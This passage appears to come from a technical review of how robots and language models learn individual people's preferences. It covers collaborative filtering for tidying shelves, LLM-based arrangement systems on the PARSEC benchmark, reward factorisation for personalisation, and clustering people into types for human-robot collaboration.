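*Robot, Organize my Shelves!*, an earlier conference paper by Abdo, Stachniss and colleagues on the same work, reports two measures. The first is the *F-score*, which combines the share of the robot's predictions of a given answer that are right with the share of true cases of that answer that it finds. The score is averaged here over "together" and "apart", and a perfect score is 1. The second measure is how often the robot recovers a person's full arrangement, with the right number of boxes and the right toys in each. The paper compares collaborative filtering with a simple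 method that fills each gap with the average rating for the pair.

With 50 to 300 of the 325 pairs as probes, collaborative filtering had an F-score of 0.98 to 0.99, while the averages reached 0.89. The difference was larger for full arrangements, where a few wrong pairs can spoil the result. With 300 pairs known, collaborative filtering recovered about 80% of arrangements, compared with 56% to 58% for the averages. It recovered 55% with 100 well-chosen pairs, but needed at least 200 to recover more than half when the robot picked its probes at random.

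When nobody had rated a toy, the robot used a toy shop's hierarchy and found the right box 83% of the time. It could not make a prediction for a flashlight because the hierarchy contained nothing similar.

These figures are less impressive than they look, because when 300 of the 325 pairs are known, nearly all the others can be deduced. If the car is with the ball and the ball is with the robot, the car must be with the robot. The factorisation doesn't use this rule, and the clustering step can still fail when a few predictions are wrong or it picks the wrong number of boxes.

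The data also come from fewer people than the size of the matrix suggests. The researchers enlarged the matrix by making 50 copies of each person's column and keeping a random 78 ratings in each copy, so its 750 columns represent only 15 people. The conference paper doesn't mention removing a person's own copies before predicting their hidden ratings. If the copies stayed in, the matrix already contained almost all the hidden ratings, because 50 samples of one person's ratings would together cover almost every pair. If the researchers removed them, the program had only 14 people to learn from. Either way, the toy experiment is weak evidence that the method works for a new person.

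### Asking about groceries

The grocery experiment is a much better test. Abdo and colleagues recruited 1,284 people through a crowdsourcing service and asked them whether they would put pairs of common groceries, such as flour, tea and canned beans, on the same shelf. The answers "no", "maybe" and "yes" counted as 0, 0.5 and 1. Each person rated 28 to 36 of the possible pairs of 22 groceries, so only 16% of the matrix of ratings had an entry.

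In each of 50 rounds, the researchers picked 50 people, gave the program a few of each person's answers and had it predict the rest.

| Pairs known for each person | Method | F-score |
|---|---|---|
| 8, chosen from clusters | Collaborative filtering | 0.60 |
| 12, at random | Collaborative filtering | 0.60 |
| 20 | Collaborative filtering | 0.63 |
| 20 | Average rating for the pair | 0.45 |

Choosing the questions well reduced the number needed by about four. Increasing the number of questions from 8 to 20 raised the score by only 0.03. With many questions, random ones did slightly better than chosen ones, but by then the robot had used almost all the available answers.

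An F-score of 0.63 is far from reliable, but most of the errors were between "maybe" and one of the other answers, and a robot does little harm by separating two items the person was unsure about. With four probes, the average error was above 0.25 for 80 of the 179 pairs, and this fell to 21 pairs with 16 or more probes.

The gap between 0.63 and 0.45 is the clearest evidence in this work that people's tastes have structure worth learning. The averages also use data about other people, and they predict well for any pair people agree on. They fail when people split into groups with different preferences, because the average describes neither group and doesn't change as the robot learns more about the person.

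The predictions also got better as more people rated an object. For 20 of the groceries, the researchers started with few columns that included the object and added more, 25 at a time. The F-score kept rising, while the averages improved little. A household robot could therefore become more accurate about a new product as other households start buying it. Before anyone has rated a product, the robot has to rely on the shop hierarchies. The F-score averaged 0.61 for products the hierarchies covered, but bread and candy had no match in any of the three.

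### Reading shelves instead of asking

The grocery ratings were explicit feedback from people answering questions about imaginary shelves, and nobody checked whether the answers matched their own kitchens. People can be wrong about their own habits, like the drivers who misidentified their own driving style. The strongest results for collaborative filtering in tidying therefore show that it can predict what people say about pairs of groceries from their other answers.

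*StARS* (Ozbey, Doğan and colleagues, 2026) also uses explicit ratings. It applies the same kind of formula, with offsets and a product of factors, to predict which robot actions a person would find appropriate in a given scene. For instance, one person may welcome a robot serving food at a party, while another worries about the children running around it. In a data set with 444 raters, adding the personal terms to the best of five models raised the correlation between predicted and actual ratings from 0.31 to 0.57. The paper leaves learning from implicit feedback, such as corrections and interruptions, to future work.

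Abdo and colleagues describe how a robot could get its probes without asking. It looks at the shelves and gives each pair of objects a 1 if they share a shelf and a 0 if they don't. Fifteen items on shelves provide 105 probes. These overlap heavily, since fifteen choices of shelf determine all of them, but they are still far more than the handful of answers a person might give.

The evidence that collaborative filtering works here comes from small tests. In the toy test, the researchers derived the ratings from the contents of the boxes. In the grocery test, 15 people arranged 17 items on up to six shelves, and the program used part of each arrangement to predict the rest. Its prediction error was between 0.19 and 0.41, compared with 0.36 to 0.54 for predictions based on averages.

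The researchers then used these arrangements to test a PR2, a two-armed research robot. In each of 25 runs, they set up the shelves as one of the 15 people had, moved two items to a table and had the robot put them back. It chose the correct shelf for 82% of the items, which is a good result with up to six shelves to choose from, though the researchers had told it where the other 15 items were. In a separate demonstration, they used a camera to recognise the objects on the shelves.

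All these people arranged the objects because a researcher asked them to, so their shelves are closer to demonstrations than to the kitchens a household robot would find. The tests show that the method can use an arrangement as input, but they don't establish whether ordinary kitchens reveal preferences equally well.

Pairs on different shelves are the most doubtful part of the data. Hu, Koren and Volinsky, in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, point out that records of what people buy or watch contain little evidence of what they dislike, since someone who hasn't watched a film may just not have heard of it. Shelf data does include a 0 for every separated pair, but that 0 may only mean that a shelf was full, as with the pans. If someone wants all six of their baking ingredients together but has to put two of them on another shelf, the robot wrongly records a 0 for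 eight of the 15 pairs.

A robot could allow for this by giving the zeros less weight than the ones in the loss, and less still when a shelf is full. Koren and colleagues mention that matrix factorisation can take confidence levels into account, so this would need no new method, though the robot would have to detect when a shelf is full.

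## What has replaced or extended collaborative filtering since?

Collaborative filtering first needs preferences from many people about the same objects. Researchers have since tried two ways around this. One is to have a large language model find the pattern in a single person's earlier arrangements, without comparing that person to anyone else. The other still learns from many people, but it shares reward functions between them, so it can also score items nobody has rated.

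### Turning examples into rules

*TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023) argues that preference data from many users are expensive to collect and may generalise poorly if the dataset is too small. Its robot needs only a few typed examples from its own user. Suppose the user types that yellow shirts and white socks go in the drawer, while dark purple and black shirts go in the closet. A language model summarises these examples as a rule that light-coloured clothes go in the drawer and dark ones in the closet. It then applies the rule to clothes the user never mentioned, such as black socks or a beige shirt.

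Generalizing from "yellow" and "white" to "light-coloured" requires knowledge that the four examples don't contain. The language model gets it from the text it was trained on, whereas collaborative filtering would have to get it from other users' ratings. That text is also data about other people, though hardly any of it records how they tidy.

TidyBot placed 91.2% of new objects correctly in 96 written scenarios. Each scenario had two to five possible places, with two typed examples of objects that belonged in each. A physical robot put away 85.0% of objects correctly. The typed examples are explicit feedback, but later systems learn directly from how a person has arranged objects.

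APRICOT (2024), which stocks fridges, combines earlier arrangements with what is in the fridge now, and asks the user questions when the examples are ambiguous. ContextSortLM, by Ramachandruni and Chernova, asks nothing:

1. A language model writes a set of rules for each earlier arrangement.
2. It merges the rules into one structured record, which can list several acceptable places for the same object.
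3. It reads this record along with a list of what is on the shelves now, and adds the new objects to the list.

The second step is there because people are inconsistent. Someone may keep the peanut butter by the bread one week and on the top shelf the next, and a one-line summary would leave out one of those places or combine them into an overly broad rule.

NeatNet (2022) is closer to collaborative filtering. It represents an arrangement as a graph of objects and surfaces, which a neural network turns into a vector that describes the person's tidying style. Like a factor vector, this vector is useful only because the program has learned from other people's arrangements how to interpret it.

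### The PARSEC benchmark

Ramachandruni and Chernova compared these systems on PARSEC, a benchmark they published in May 2025. Online workers arranged household objects in pictures of pantries, fridges, bathroom cabinets, dressers and display shelves. The data cover 72 people, 93 object categories and 15 environments. Each person made six arrangements of one environment. A system could use five of them as examples and had to complete the sixth, which started anywhere from empty to nearly full.

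*Placement accuracy* is the share of objects that a system put on the same surface as the person did. These are the results for new people in environments that had appeared in the training data:

| System | Language model? | Evidence about the person | Placement accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextSortLM | Yes | Earlier arrangements and current scene | 0.59 |
| APRICOT, without its questions | Yes | Earlier arrangements and current scene | 0.53 |
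| TidyBot, given one earlier arrangement | Yes | Earlier arrangement | 0.44 |
| ConSOR | No | Current scene | 0.37 |
| Collaborative filtering | No | Earlier arrangements | 0.28 |
| NeatNet | No | Earlier arrangements | 0.28 |
| Brawner and Littman's method | No | Earlier arrangements and current scene | 0.23 |

The language models were not trained on PARSEC, so a robot could use them in the first home it entered. TidyBot's fall from 91% to 44% shows how much easier the written scenarios were. Ramachandruni and Chernova compared fridges and found that one person's arrangements varied more than arrangements generated from a fixed rule.

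But the benchmark is a poor test of collaborative filtering. The grocery study by Abdo and colleagues had about 210 ratings for each pair of objects. PARSEC's 93 categories make 4,278 possible pairs, and no pair can have ratings from more than 72 people. NeatNet and Brawner and Littman's method had even less data, because they learn one environment at a time and had data from about four people for each. Ramachandruni and Chernova blame the lack of data for those two methods' results, but they think collaborative filtering failed because pairs of objects leave out too much of the wider scene. The shortage of users could also explain that failure, and PARSEC's results can't show which explanation is right.

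The accuracy measure also penalizes a method that predicts groups. If someone uses two identical shelves interchangeably, a system can group their mugs perfectly and still score zero for choosing the other shelf.

The scores also don't show what language models can do today, because all three systems used a June 2023 version of GPT-4. And APRICOT couldn't ask the questions it was designed to ask.

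### What raters thought of the arrangements

Ramachandruni and Chernova also asked 108 online raters to study a person's earlier arrangements and judge how four systems had completed a new one. Raters could mark any number of them as a perfect match:

| Judged a perfect match | Identical shelves in a column | Identical shelves in a grid | Mixed surfaces, such as a fridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextSortLM | 40.5% | 37.8% | 60.7% |
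| APRICOT, without its questions | 45.2% | 43.2% | 7.1% |
| TidyBot, given one earlier arrangement | 21.4% | 27.0% | 25.0% |
| ConSOR | 26.2% | 24.3% | 28.6% |
| None of the four | 16.7% | 27.0% | 3.6% |

ContextSortLM's lead over APRICOT disappeared wherever the shelves were identical. When raters ranked the arrangements, few of the differences between systems were statistically significant. The raters tolerated most variations but disliked unsuitable objects in places with a special purpose, such as the vegetable drawer. This suggests that many placements counted as errors in the accuracy figures would not bother anyone much.

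The raters were guessing at a stranger's preferences, though, and some wrote that those preferences were unclear. They also saw only cases where all four systems disagreed, and none of the arrangements came from collaborative filtering.

### Learning from one person alone

The language model may not have been responsible for ContextSortLM's score. Collin and Ayub (2026), in *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance*, trained a small model from scratch for each person, using only that person's five earlier arrangements. It matched ContextSortLM's accuracy of 0.59 on PARSEC without using a language model.

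The model hides up to six objects from an earlier arrangement and learns to predict where they were. It scores each surface s for an object x with

score(x, s) = E(x) · v(s) + b(s)

where E(x) is a learned vector for the object and b(s) is an offset for the surface. The vector v(s) combines what the model has learned about the surface with the objects on it now and a summary of the whole scene. This is the formula from collaborative filtering, with an object and a surface in place of a pair and a person.

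On this benchmark, the small model matched GPT-4 after learning from five arrangements of the same furniture, without any outside knowledge. A robot in its first week in a home wouldn't have five arrangements. The small model also has no information about objects missing from the person's history, so a language model or other people's data should help most with those.

Collin and Ayub also combined the two approaches, using ContextSortLM's answer only when the small model scored its top two surfaces almost equally. This happened for 23% of objects, and accuracy rose to 0.61. They chose the cut-off for a near tie by trying several on predictions the models had already made, which may have slightly inflated the combined system's accuracy. They also reused the old GPT-4 predictions, so their result doesn't show how a newer language model would do on PARSEC.

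They did run ContextSortLM with a newer model, Llama 3.3, on a different benchmark, which includes objects that the user would rather leave out of the room. ContextSortLM placed 30% of the other objects correctly, compared with 17% for the small model. But it recognised only 22% of the objects to leave out, compared with 56% for the small model. A language model invented all 30 users in this benchmark, so these results are weak evidence about real homes.

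*OMAR* (Kreis, Menon and colleagues, 2026) uses no user history, only the state of the room. The robot photographs a shelf from several angles and records each object's contents, packaging and orientation, and whether it is edible. A language model then infers how the shelf is organised and ranks the places where a new object would fit. The robot's placements were more coherent than those of a system that considered only geometry, but a coherent placement isn't necessarily the one the owner would choose.

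### The reasons behind an arrangement

A rule such as "light-coloured clothes in the drawer" describes where things go but not why. Fashae, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, work first released in December 2025, propose four reasons:

- **Spatial practicality:** the object fits best there.
- **Habitual convenience:** things in frequent use are easy to reach.
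- **Semantic coherence:** things that people use together stay together.
- **Commonsense appropriateness:** other people would expect to find the object there.

In the study, 63 people arranged objects in pictures of a kitchen and a living room, then rated statements about their reasons. The ratings fell into four groups that broadly matched the proposed reasons, though some statements fitted two groups. People who reported more attention to space, habit or things that belong together were also more satisfied with their arrangements, but the link for common sense was not statistically significant.

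People often disagreed about where things should go. The average overlap between two people's arrangements was 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, so they chose the same place for about two objects in five. Agreement was higher in the kitchen (0.33) than in the living room (0.22).

Fashae and colleagues then turned the four reasons into a reward function:

R(X) = w₁f₁(X) + w₂f₂(X) + w₃f₃(X) + w₄f₄(X)

Each f scores an arrangement X on one of the reasons, and each weight w is how much a particular person cares about that reason. The researchers picked four people to represent different weightings and used a planner to search for arrangements that scored highly for each of them. The planner put between 40% and 90% of objects where the person had. Four people are too few to show how much the personal weights contributed, especially because the planner also used data from all the participants about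 where objects usually go.

The weights came from the questionnaire, so this method doesn't yet learn from implicit signals. A robot could try to infer them from behaviour, as PIE does with its weights. Unlike with a factor vector, the person could read the weights and correct them, for instance by telling the robot to give convenience less weight.

### Sharing reward functions between people

Fashae and colleagues chose their four criteria by hand. *Reward factorisation* learns the criteria from many people's choices:

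r_u = w_u · φ

Here r_u is the reward function of user u, φ is a list of *basis rewards* that all users share, and w_u is the user's own list of weights. This is the dot product from collaborative filtering, with a learned function replacing the item's vector. The function can score a new jar of honey from its description before anybody has rated it.

Researchers developed these methods for language models, where φ scores a reply to a user's request. Suppose the two basis rewards are brevity and warmth, and reply A scores (2, 0) while reply B scores (0, 1). A user with weights (0.7, 0.3) gives A a reward of 1.4 and B a reward of 0.3. Under the Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1, this user chooses A with probability 0.75. For a user with weights (0.2, 0.8), the rewards are 0.4 and 0.8, and the probability of choosing A falls to 0.40.

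*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) starts from an existing reward model, which describes each reply with 4,096 numbers, and learns to condense these into a few basis rewards. It fits the basis rewards and each training user's weights on them together, to make those users' recorded choices as probable as possible. For a new user, it keeps the basis rewards fixed and fits only the weights.

LoRe's weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. It can therefore represent a user as indifferent to brevity, but not as disliking it, unless another basis reward favours long replies. The constraint also fixes the scale of the reward, so LoRe can't represent one user as more consistent than another. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) presents PReF, which can represent this difference because it leaves the weights free.

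### How many comparisons a new user must give

PReF needs 10 to 20 answers from a new user, partly because it chooses its questions carefully. Each question asks the user to pick one of two replies. If d is the difference between the replies' basis rewards, PReF looks for the question with the largest value of

√(d · H⁻¹d), where H = λI + Σ p(1 − p) ddᵀ

The sum runs over the questions the user has already answered, p is the predicted probability that the user chooses the first reply in each, I is the identity matrix, and λ sets how strongly the method pulls the weights toward zero.

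Suppose λ = 1 and the user has answered four questions in which the replies differed by 1 in brevity and not at all in warmth, with p = 0.5 each time. The entry for brevity in H is 1 + 4 × 0.25 = 2, while the entry for warmth is still 1. Another question about brevity would score √(1/2) = 0.71, and one about warmth would score 1, so PReF selects the one about warmth. In tests, 15 questions chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 chosen at random.

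Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF on 28 volunteers. Each compared 15 pairs of replies so that the program could learn their weights, then 15 more pairs that each set GPT-4o's default reply against a personalised one. They preferred the personalised reply 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). This is encouraging because the basis rewards came entirely from simulated users. But the volunteers didn't compare their personalised replies with replies tailored to somebody else, so part of the gain could come from changes that most people would like.

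Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on three datasets. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) later tested it again in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*. The table shows how often each method predicted a new user's choice between two replies. The "shared" columns show results for a single reward function fitted to everyone.

| Data | Comparisons per new user (Bose) | Shared (Bose) | LoRe (Bose) | Shared (Lee) | LoRe (Lee) |
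|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, simulated users with very diverse tastes | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% | 90.5% | 88.6% |
| Reddit TL;DR, summaries judged by 40 workers | 50 | 60.0% | 66.2% | 59.0% | 61.0% |
| PRISM, conversations with people from 75 countries | About 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% | 60.2% | 59.7% |

In the original tests, LoRe scored 6 to 10 points higher than the shared reward function. In the later tests, it scored 2 points higher on the summaries and lower on the other two. Lee and colleagues built every method on a much smaller language model, which may explain some of the difference. Either way, the gains clearly depend on more than the formula. PersonalLLM's design also favours LoRe, because each simulated user's reward is a weighted mix of ten existing reward models, the same structure LoRe assumes.

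PReF did worse in the same tests. On PersonalLLM, it predicted 94.4% of choices by users from the training data but only 81.1% of choices by new users, well below the shared reward function's accuracy. The tests supplied a fixed set of comparisons for each user, so PReF probably couldn't benefit from choosing its questions.

Lee and colleagues argue that both methods estimate each new user's weights in isolation and ignore how uncertain the estimate is. Their method represents a user as a probability distribution, which narrows as the user makes more comparisons. It uses what it has learned about the whole population to keep the distribution in a plausible range. It reached 95.1% for new users on PersonalLLM. On PRISM, its lead over the next-best method was largest, at 1.9 points, when the new user had given one comparison.

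*A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) loosens the assumption that everyone's reward is a mix of the same basis rewards. The method adjusts a reward model's parameters separately for each user but forces the adjustments to share a common component. Its accuracy on the Reddit summaries was 74.65%, compared with 73.25% for the best earlier method. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) applies meta-learning to the same problem, much as meta-IRL applies it to demonstrations.

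### Could a robot use shared rewards?

LoRe and PReF learn from explicit comparisons between pieces of text, and neither paper tests a robot, but the mathematics would carry over easily. PIE already represents a cook's preferences as w · φ, with eight features that its designers wrote by hand. Reward factorisation could learn those features from many cooks. If some cooks avoided messy tubs, messiness might emerge as a basis reward even if no designer had thought of it. Cooks' actions could also supply the comparisons, since someone who adds the cheese while the sauce is within reach has, in effect, compared the two and chosen the cheese.

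Such comparisons are less trustworthy than explicit ones, because the robot may be wrong about which options the person had. Learning basis rewards as PReF does also requires many people to judge the same pairs of replies. Few data sets have this overlap, so Shenfeld and colleagues relied mostly on language models playing the part of users. Data from kitchens would overlap even less, since two cooks rarely face exactly the same choice.

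Some evidence suggests that the explicit comparisons aren't essential. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) tested a factorised model that needed no labelled comparisons from its users, and found that it matched the strongest reward-factorisation method in a test that included LoRe and PReF. That test was also about generating text.

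## How can a robot use the idea that people fall into a few types?

Factor vectors and reward weights give each person their own position in a continuous space of tastes. A cruder approach sorts people into a few types and treats everyone of the same type alike. The robot then only has to work out which type a person is, and a few of that person's actions may be enough to tell.

In *Efficient Model Learning for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, Nikolaidis, Gu and colleagues (2014) built a complete system on this idea. In their main task, a person places screws in three positions and a robot drills each one. Some people want the robot to wait until all the screws are in place. Others want it to drill each screw as soon as it is in place, which is faster. The researchers call the first type "safe" and the second "efficient".

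### Finding the types

The system learns from recorded sequences of actions in which the person and the robot swap roles. The person does the drilling, which shows when they would like it done. This avoids PIE's assumption that people's own actions reveal what they want from the robot.

A program then sorts the sequences without any labels. It describes each type by a table of how often one action follows another. For example, drilling follows every placement in an efficient sequence, but only the last of the three in a safe one. The program starts with random tables. It assigns each sequence to the table that makes it most probable, then recalculates each table from its assigned sequences. It repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing.

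To decide how many types there are, the program tries every number from 2 to 10 and picks the one with the highest score:

score = log-likelihood − (K / 2) × log n

K is the number of probabilities the program has to estimate, and n is the number of sequences. With seven possible actions, each extra type adds 42 probabilities. With 54 sequences, an extra type has to raise the log-likelihood by about 84 to be worth including. This requirement keeps the program from adding a type for every quirk, but it also means that a small data set will tend to produce few types, however much people vary. Because the search starts at two types, the program will always divide people into types, even if there are none.

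The 54 sequences came from 18 people. The researchers repeatedly left one person out, found the types from the other 17 people's sequences, and assigned that person to one of them. The program found two types every time, and its assignments matched a human expert's labels 96.5% of the time. Nikolaidis and colleagues attribute this accuracy to a clear gap between the two groups, so other tasks may be harder.

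Finally, the system uses IRL to learn a reward function for each type. It looks for feature weights that would make a planner produce, on average, the same features as people of that type did.

Pooling people's demonstrations like this helps the robot when someone later works differently from how they demonstrated the task. The researchers simulated people who strayed further and further from the order in which they had placed the screws during their demonstrations. A robot that had learned only from the person's own demonstrations did worse as the differences grew. The robot that used types did not, because its reward function came from everyone in the group, including people who had placed the screws in other orders.

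### Planning with a hidden type

A *Markov decision process* describes a task by its states, the available actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the rewards. In a *mixed-observability Markov decision process*, the robot can see only part of the state. Here it can see how far the task has progressed but not the person's type.

The robot keeps a *belief*, which is a probability for each type, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each observation. The starting belief can come from a few demonstrations by the new person. The robot's plan gives an action for each combination of visible state and belief. There are infinitely many possible beliefs, so the planning program works with a sample of those the robot could reach.

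A robot that plans over its beliefs can wait when waiting is worthwhile. Suppose a robot is holding a box and doesn't know whether the person wants to work on the left or the right side first. It gains 10 points for presenting the correct side, loses 10 for presenting the wrong side, and loses 1 for waiting. While it waits, it sees a hand movement that indicates the correct side 80% of the time.

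If the robot's belief in each type is 0.5, moving immediately is worth 0 on average. Waiting for one hand movement and then following it is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 5, so the robot should wait. Once its belief in one type reaches 0.97, moving immediately is worth 9.4. Waiting would then be worth at most 9, even if the next hand movement revealed the person's type with certainty, so the robot should move.

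Nikolaidis and colleagues demonstrated this behaviour on an industrial robot that held a box for sanding or similar finishing work. The worker first walked to the right, and the robot stayed still. When the worker turned back to the left, the robot's belief shifted, and it presented the left side of the box. If it had acted on its first guess, it would have presented the wrong side.

However, the researchers wrote the rule for how likely each hand position was for each type of person, rather than having the system learn it from data. A robot in a new workplace would need a new rule, or a way to learn one.

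### A test of the types with people

The following year, Nikolaidis, Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the system with 36 people on the box task (*Efficient Model Learning from Joint-Action Demonstrations for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*). Demonstrations from 15 other people had produced four types, which differed in whether the box went to the left or right and whether it was tilted and lowered.

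Each participant worked with the robot in three ways: telling it how to move, letting it act on the learned types, and letting it act on types and reward functions that an expert had written by hand. The analysis covers 30 people. The researchers excluded two who had skipped questions, then removed four more at random to keep the groups equal.

| | Spoken commands | Expert's types | Learned types |
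|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to finish | 107.4 s | 111.4 s | 102.8 s |
| Average time the person was idle | 89.8 s | 92.9 s | 85.2 s |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Participants agreed more strongly that the robot anticipated their actions when it used types, whether learned or written by the expert. They also found it more responsive with the learned types than with the expert's, which suggests that the automatic method can at least replace writing the types by hand.

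When the researchers looked at the four working positions separately, they found that commanding the robot was significantly faster in one and using the learned types was faster in two. Participants had trouble working out how to move the box in the harder positions, so they had more to gain from a robot that did it for them. The researchers did this analysis after the main result, so it is weaker evidence. Some participants also said they preferred to be in control.

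A deeper problem is that the experiment provides little evidence that people themselves fall into four types. The researchers told participants where to stand and which side of the box to finish, and the best box position depended on both. Every participant worked on both sides, so the same person would have belonged to different types during one session. The experiment does show that a robot can recognise which of several plans a person needs.

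### Types at two levels

In *Two-Stage Clustering of Human Preferences for Action Prediction in Assembly Tasks*, Nemlekar, Modi and colleagues (2021) asked 20 people to build an IKEA bookcase in whatever order they liked, and 18 finished it. The bookcase has 17 parts and 32 connections, so few people are likely to make all the connections in the same order.

Much of that variation doesn't matter to a robot that only fetches parts. If two people attach identical shelves in different orders, the robot still brings each of them a shelf. Nemlekar and colleagues therefore group consecutive connections that need the same parts into an *event*, such as "attach the shelves". They first sort people by the order of their events, then sort them again by how they carry out each event.

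The first stage produced three types. The second stage split the people who attached all the shelves in one go into two groups. The first group attached one side of every shelf before starting on the other side, while the second group attached both sides of each shelf before moving on to the next. A robot helping the second group has to wait longer between shelves.

The researchers then left out one person at a time and predicted which part, if any, that person would need next:

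| How the program grouped people | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| By single connections | 69.3% |
| By events | 79.6% |
| By events, then by how they carried out each event | 82.0% |

Both improvements were statistically significant, but the first was much larger. Most of the gain came from ignoring differences the robot didn't need to account for.

The way the robot assigns a new person to a type also shows where the method breaks down. Suppose there are N people in the training data and n of them belong to a certain type. If m of those n people have matched the new person's events exactly so far, then

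score of the type = (n / N) × (m / n) = m / N

The size of the type cancels out, so the robot picks the type with the most exact matches. If the new person does something that nobody in the training data did, every type scores zero. The robot then has to choose at random, even if the person differs from one type by a single step. Nemlekar and colleagues report that accuracy dropped for people who belonged to no cluster, and give four of the 18 as examples. It also dropped at points where people who had worked identically began to work differently.

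They then tested whether such predictions were useful in an online assembly game. The 52 people who completed everything took 55.8 seconds on average with help and 66.9 without. Comparing help with no help can't show how much of the saving came from adapting to each person. A robot that brought everyone the parts in the most common order might have saved nearly as much time.

### Learning from a practice task

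Another drawback of using types in a workshop is that somebody has to record many people doing the job before the robot can help. A factory that builds one satellite to order has no such recordings. In *Towards Transferring Human Preferences from Canonical to Actual Assembly Tasks* (Nemlekar, Guan and colleagues, 2021), the robot instead learns from the person it will help as they do a short practice task. This assumes that their preferences will carry over to the actual job.

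This requires features that make sense in both tasks. The researchers use six. Two record whether the person keeps using the same part or the same tool. The other four concern when the person does work that takes physical or mental effort, with one feature for leaving it until late and one for doing it early:

late-effort feature = progress × effort

early-effort feature = (1 − progress) × effort

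Progress runs from 0 at the start of the task to 1 at the end. Suppose two actions have efforts of 6 and 2, and the person does one at progress 0.1 and the other at 0.9. Doing the harder action last gives a late-effort total of 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 2 = 5.6, while doing it first gives 2.4. A person with a high weight on this feature would do the harder action last. Because progress is a fraction, the same weight applies to a task of any length.

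In the first study, 19 people did a six-step practice task and then built a model airplane in 17 steps, without a robot. The practice task took 3.8 minutes on average and the airplane 8.8. In *Transfer Learning of Human Preferences for Proactive Robot Assistance in Assembly Tasks* (Nemlekar, Dhanaraj and colleagues, 2023), 18 people did the same two tasks with a robot that fetched the parts. The system in this study could also correct the weights during the airplane task. After a wrong prediction, it fitted new weights to the person's actions so far together with the actions it predicted for the rest of the task.

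| Basis of the prediction | Correct, 2021 study | Correct, 2023 study |
|---|---|---|
| Any possible action, at random | 54.3% | – |
| Random weights | 82.8% | – |
| Random weights, then corrected | – | 79.2% |
| Weights from the practice task | 86.6% | 76.9% |
| Weights from the practice task, then corrected | – | 81.8% |

The practice task improved accuracy slightly in both studies. In the first, planning with the six features raised accuracy by 28.5 points even with random weights, and using each person's own weights added another 3.8. In the second, starting from each person's own weights instead of random ones added 2.6 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from the choice of features rather than from what the practice task revealed about the individual.

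Individual cases show why some preferences didn't carry over. One participant did the mentally demanding steps late in the practice task but did not do so on the airplane. Another left the propeller hub until last, apparently because they feared the propellers would break. The practice task contained nothing fragile, so it could not have revealed this preference.

The 2023 system can ask about such missing features when a person's action is far from its prediction. In a follow-up with 10 people, asking raised accuracy from 71% to 84%. The researchers had deliberately left out a feature they expected people to care about, so the test was favourable to the system.

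People were idle for 174 seconds on average when the robot anticipated them, compared with 184 seconds when it waited for orders. Total time did not differ significantly, but 14 of the 18 people preferred the robot that anticipated them.

A practice task can also fail because it gives people no chance to show what they want. *Selecting Source Tasks for Transfer Learning of Human Preferences* (Nemlekar, Sivagnanadasan and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to check for this in advance. The method simulates many possible sets of weights and groups those that lead to equivalent behaviour in a task. In a good practice task, sets of weights fall into different groups if they would lead to different behaviour in the real task.

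For the airplane, they compared two six-step practice tasks. In the poorer one, every action that used the same tool also used the same part, so the robot couldn't tell which of the two a person wanted to keep. In the better one, people had to choose between keeping the tool and keeping the part. Predictions for 19 people were 81% correct after the better task and 75% after the poorer one. This is a small example of the identifiability problem, which the designers could solve here by changing what people practised.

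### Leaving the number of types open

The methods for finding types so far settle on a fixed set before the new person arrives. Choi and Kim, in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, let the robot add a type when someone fits none of the existing ones. They use a *Dirichlet process*, a prior that favours large groups but always leaves some probability for a new one:

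P(existing type j | actions) ∝ n_j × P(actions | r_j)

P(new type | actions) ∝ α × P(actions | r_new)

Here n_j is the number of earlier demonstrations of type j, and r_j is its reward function. The number α sets how readily the robot adds types. For r_new, Choi and Kim use the reward function that best explains the new person's actions alone, given a general prior on rewards.

Suppose α = 1 and the robot has 20 earlier demonstrations. The new person's actions have a probability of 0.001 under every existing type and 0.05 under r_new. The existing types score 20 × 0.001 = 0.02 in total and a new type scores 1 × 0.05 = 0.05, so the probability of a new type is 0.05 / 0.07 = 0.71. With 1,000 earlier demonstrations, the probability of a new type would be only 0.05 for the same actions. As the robot gains experience, it needs stronger evidence to conclude that someone belongs to a new type.

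Choi and Kim tested this on three simulated drivers with different styles. Given a new recording from one driver, Choi and Kim's method lost about 0.3 in reward from misjudging the driver's wishes, compared with 0.41 for learning from that recording alone. An older method, which required a maximum number of types, lost 4.14 when the researchers set the maximum to the correct number, three. It tended to get stuck in a poor grouping, and did better with a maximum of six.

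They also used 12 recordings of the video game *Mario Bros.*, three from each of four players. The method found five types and put one recording in the wrong group. It also split one player between two types, so even someone with a deliberate style may not fit a single type.

*Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) gives each demonstration its own reward function instead of sorting people into types. The reward functions are drawn from a distribution that all the demonstrations share, and the program learns the distribution and the individual reward functions together. Other people's data then help narrow down what a new person probably wants, without assuming that person is identical to anyone else.

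In simulated tasks with one 50-step demonstration each, this model improved as the number of demonstrations grew. A model that assumed a single reward function for all the demonstrations slowly got worse, because each new one added another set of goals to average into that function. Neither this work nor Choi and Kim's tested a robot working with a person.

### Types or factor vectors?

The main advantage of types is that the robot needs little information about a new person. If it knows that there are only a safe type and an efficient type, one clear demonstration can be enough to identify the person's type. Estimating a factor vector with three factors and an offset, as in the grocery study, takes at least four well-chosen answers.

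Types also make planning much easier. With 726 visible states and four types, the box task had 2,904 combinations. If the robot instead had to plan for four unknown numbers, each with ten possible levels, there would be 7.26 million. Nikolaidis and colleagues say their planning program can handle hundreds of thousands of combinations.

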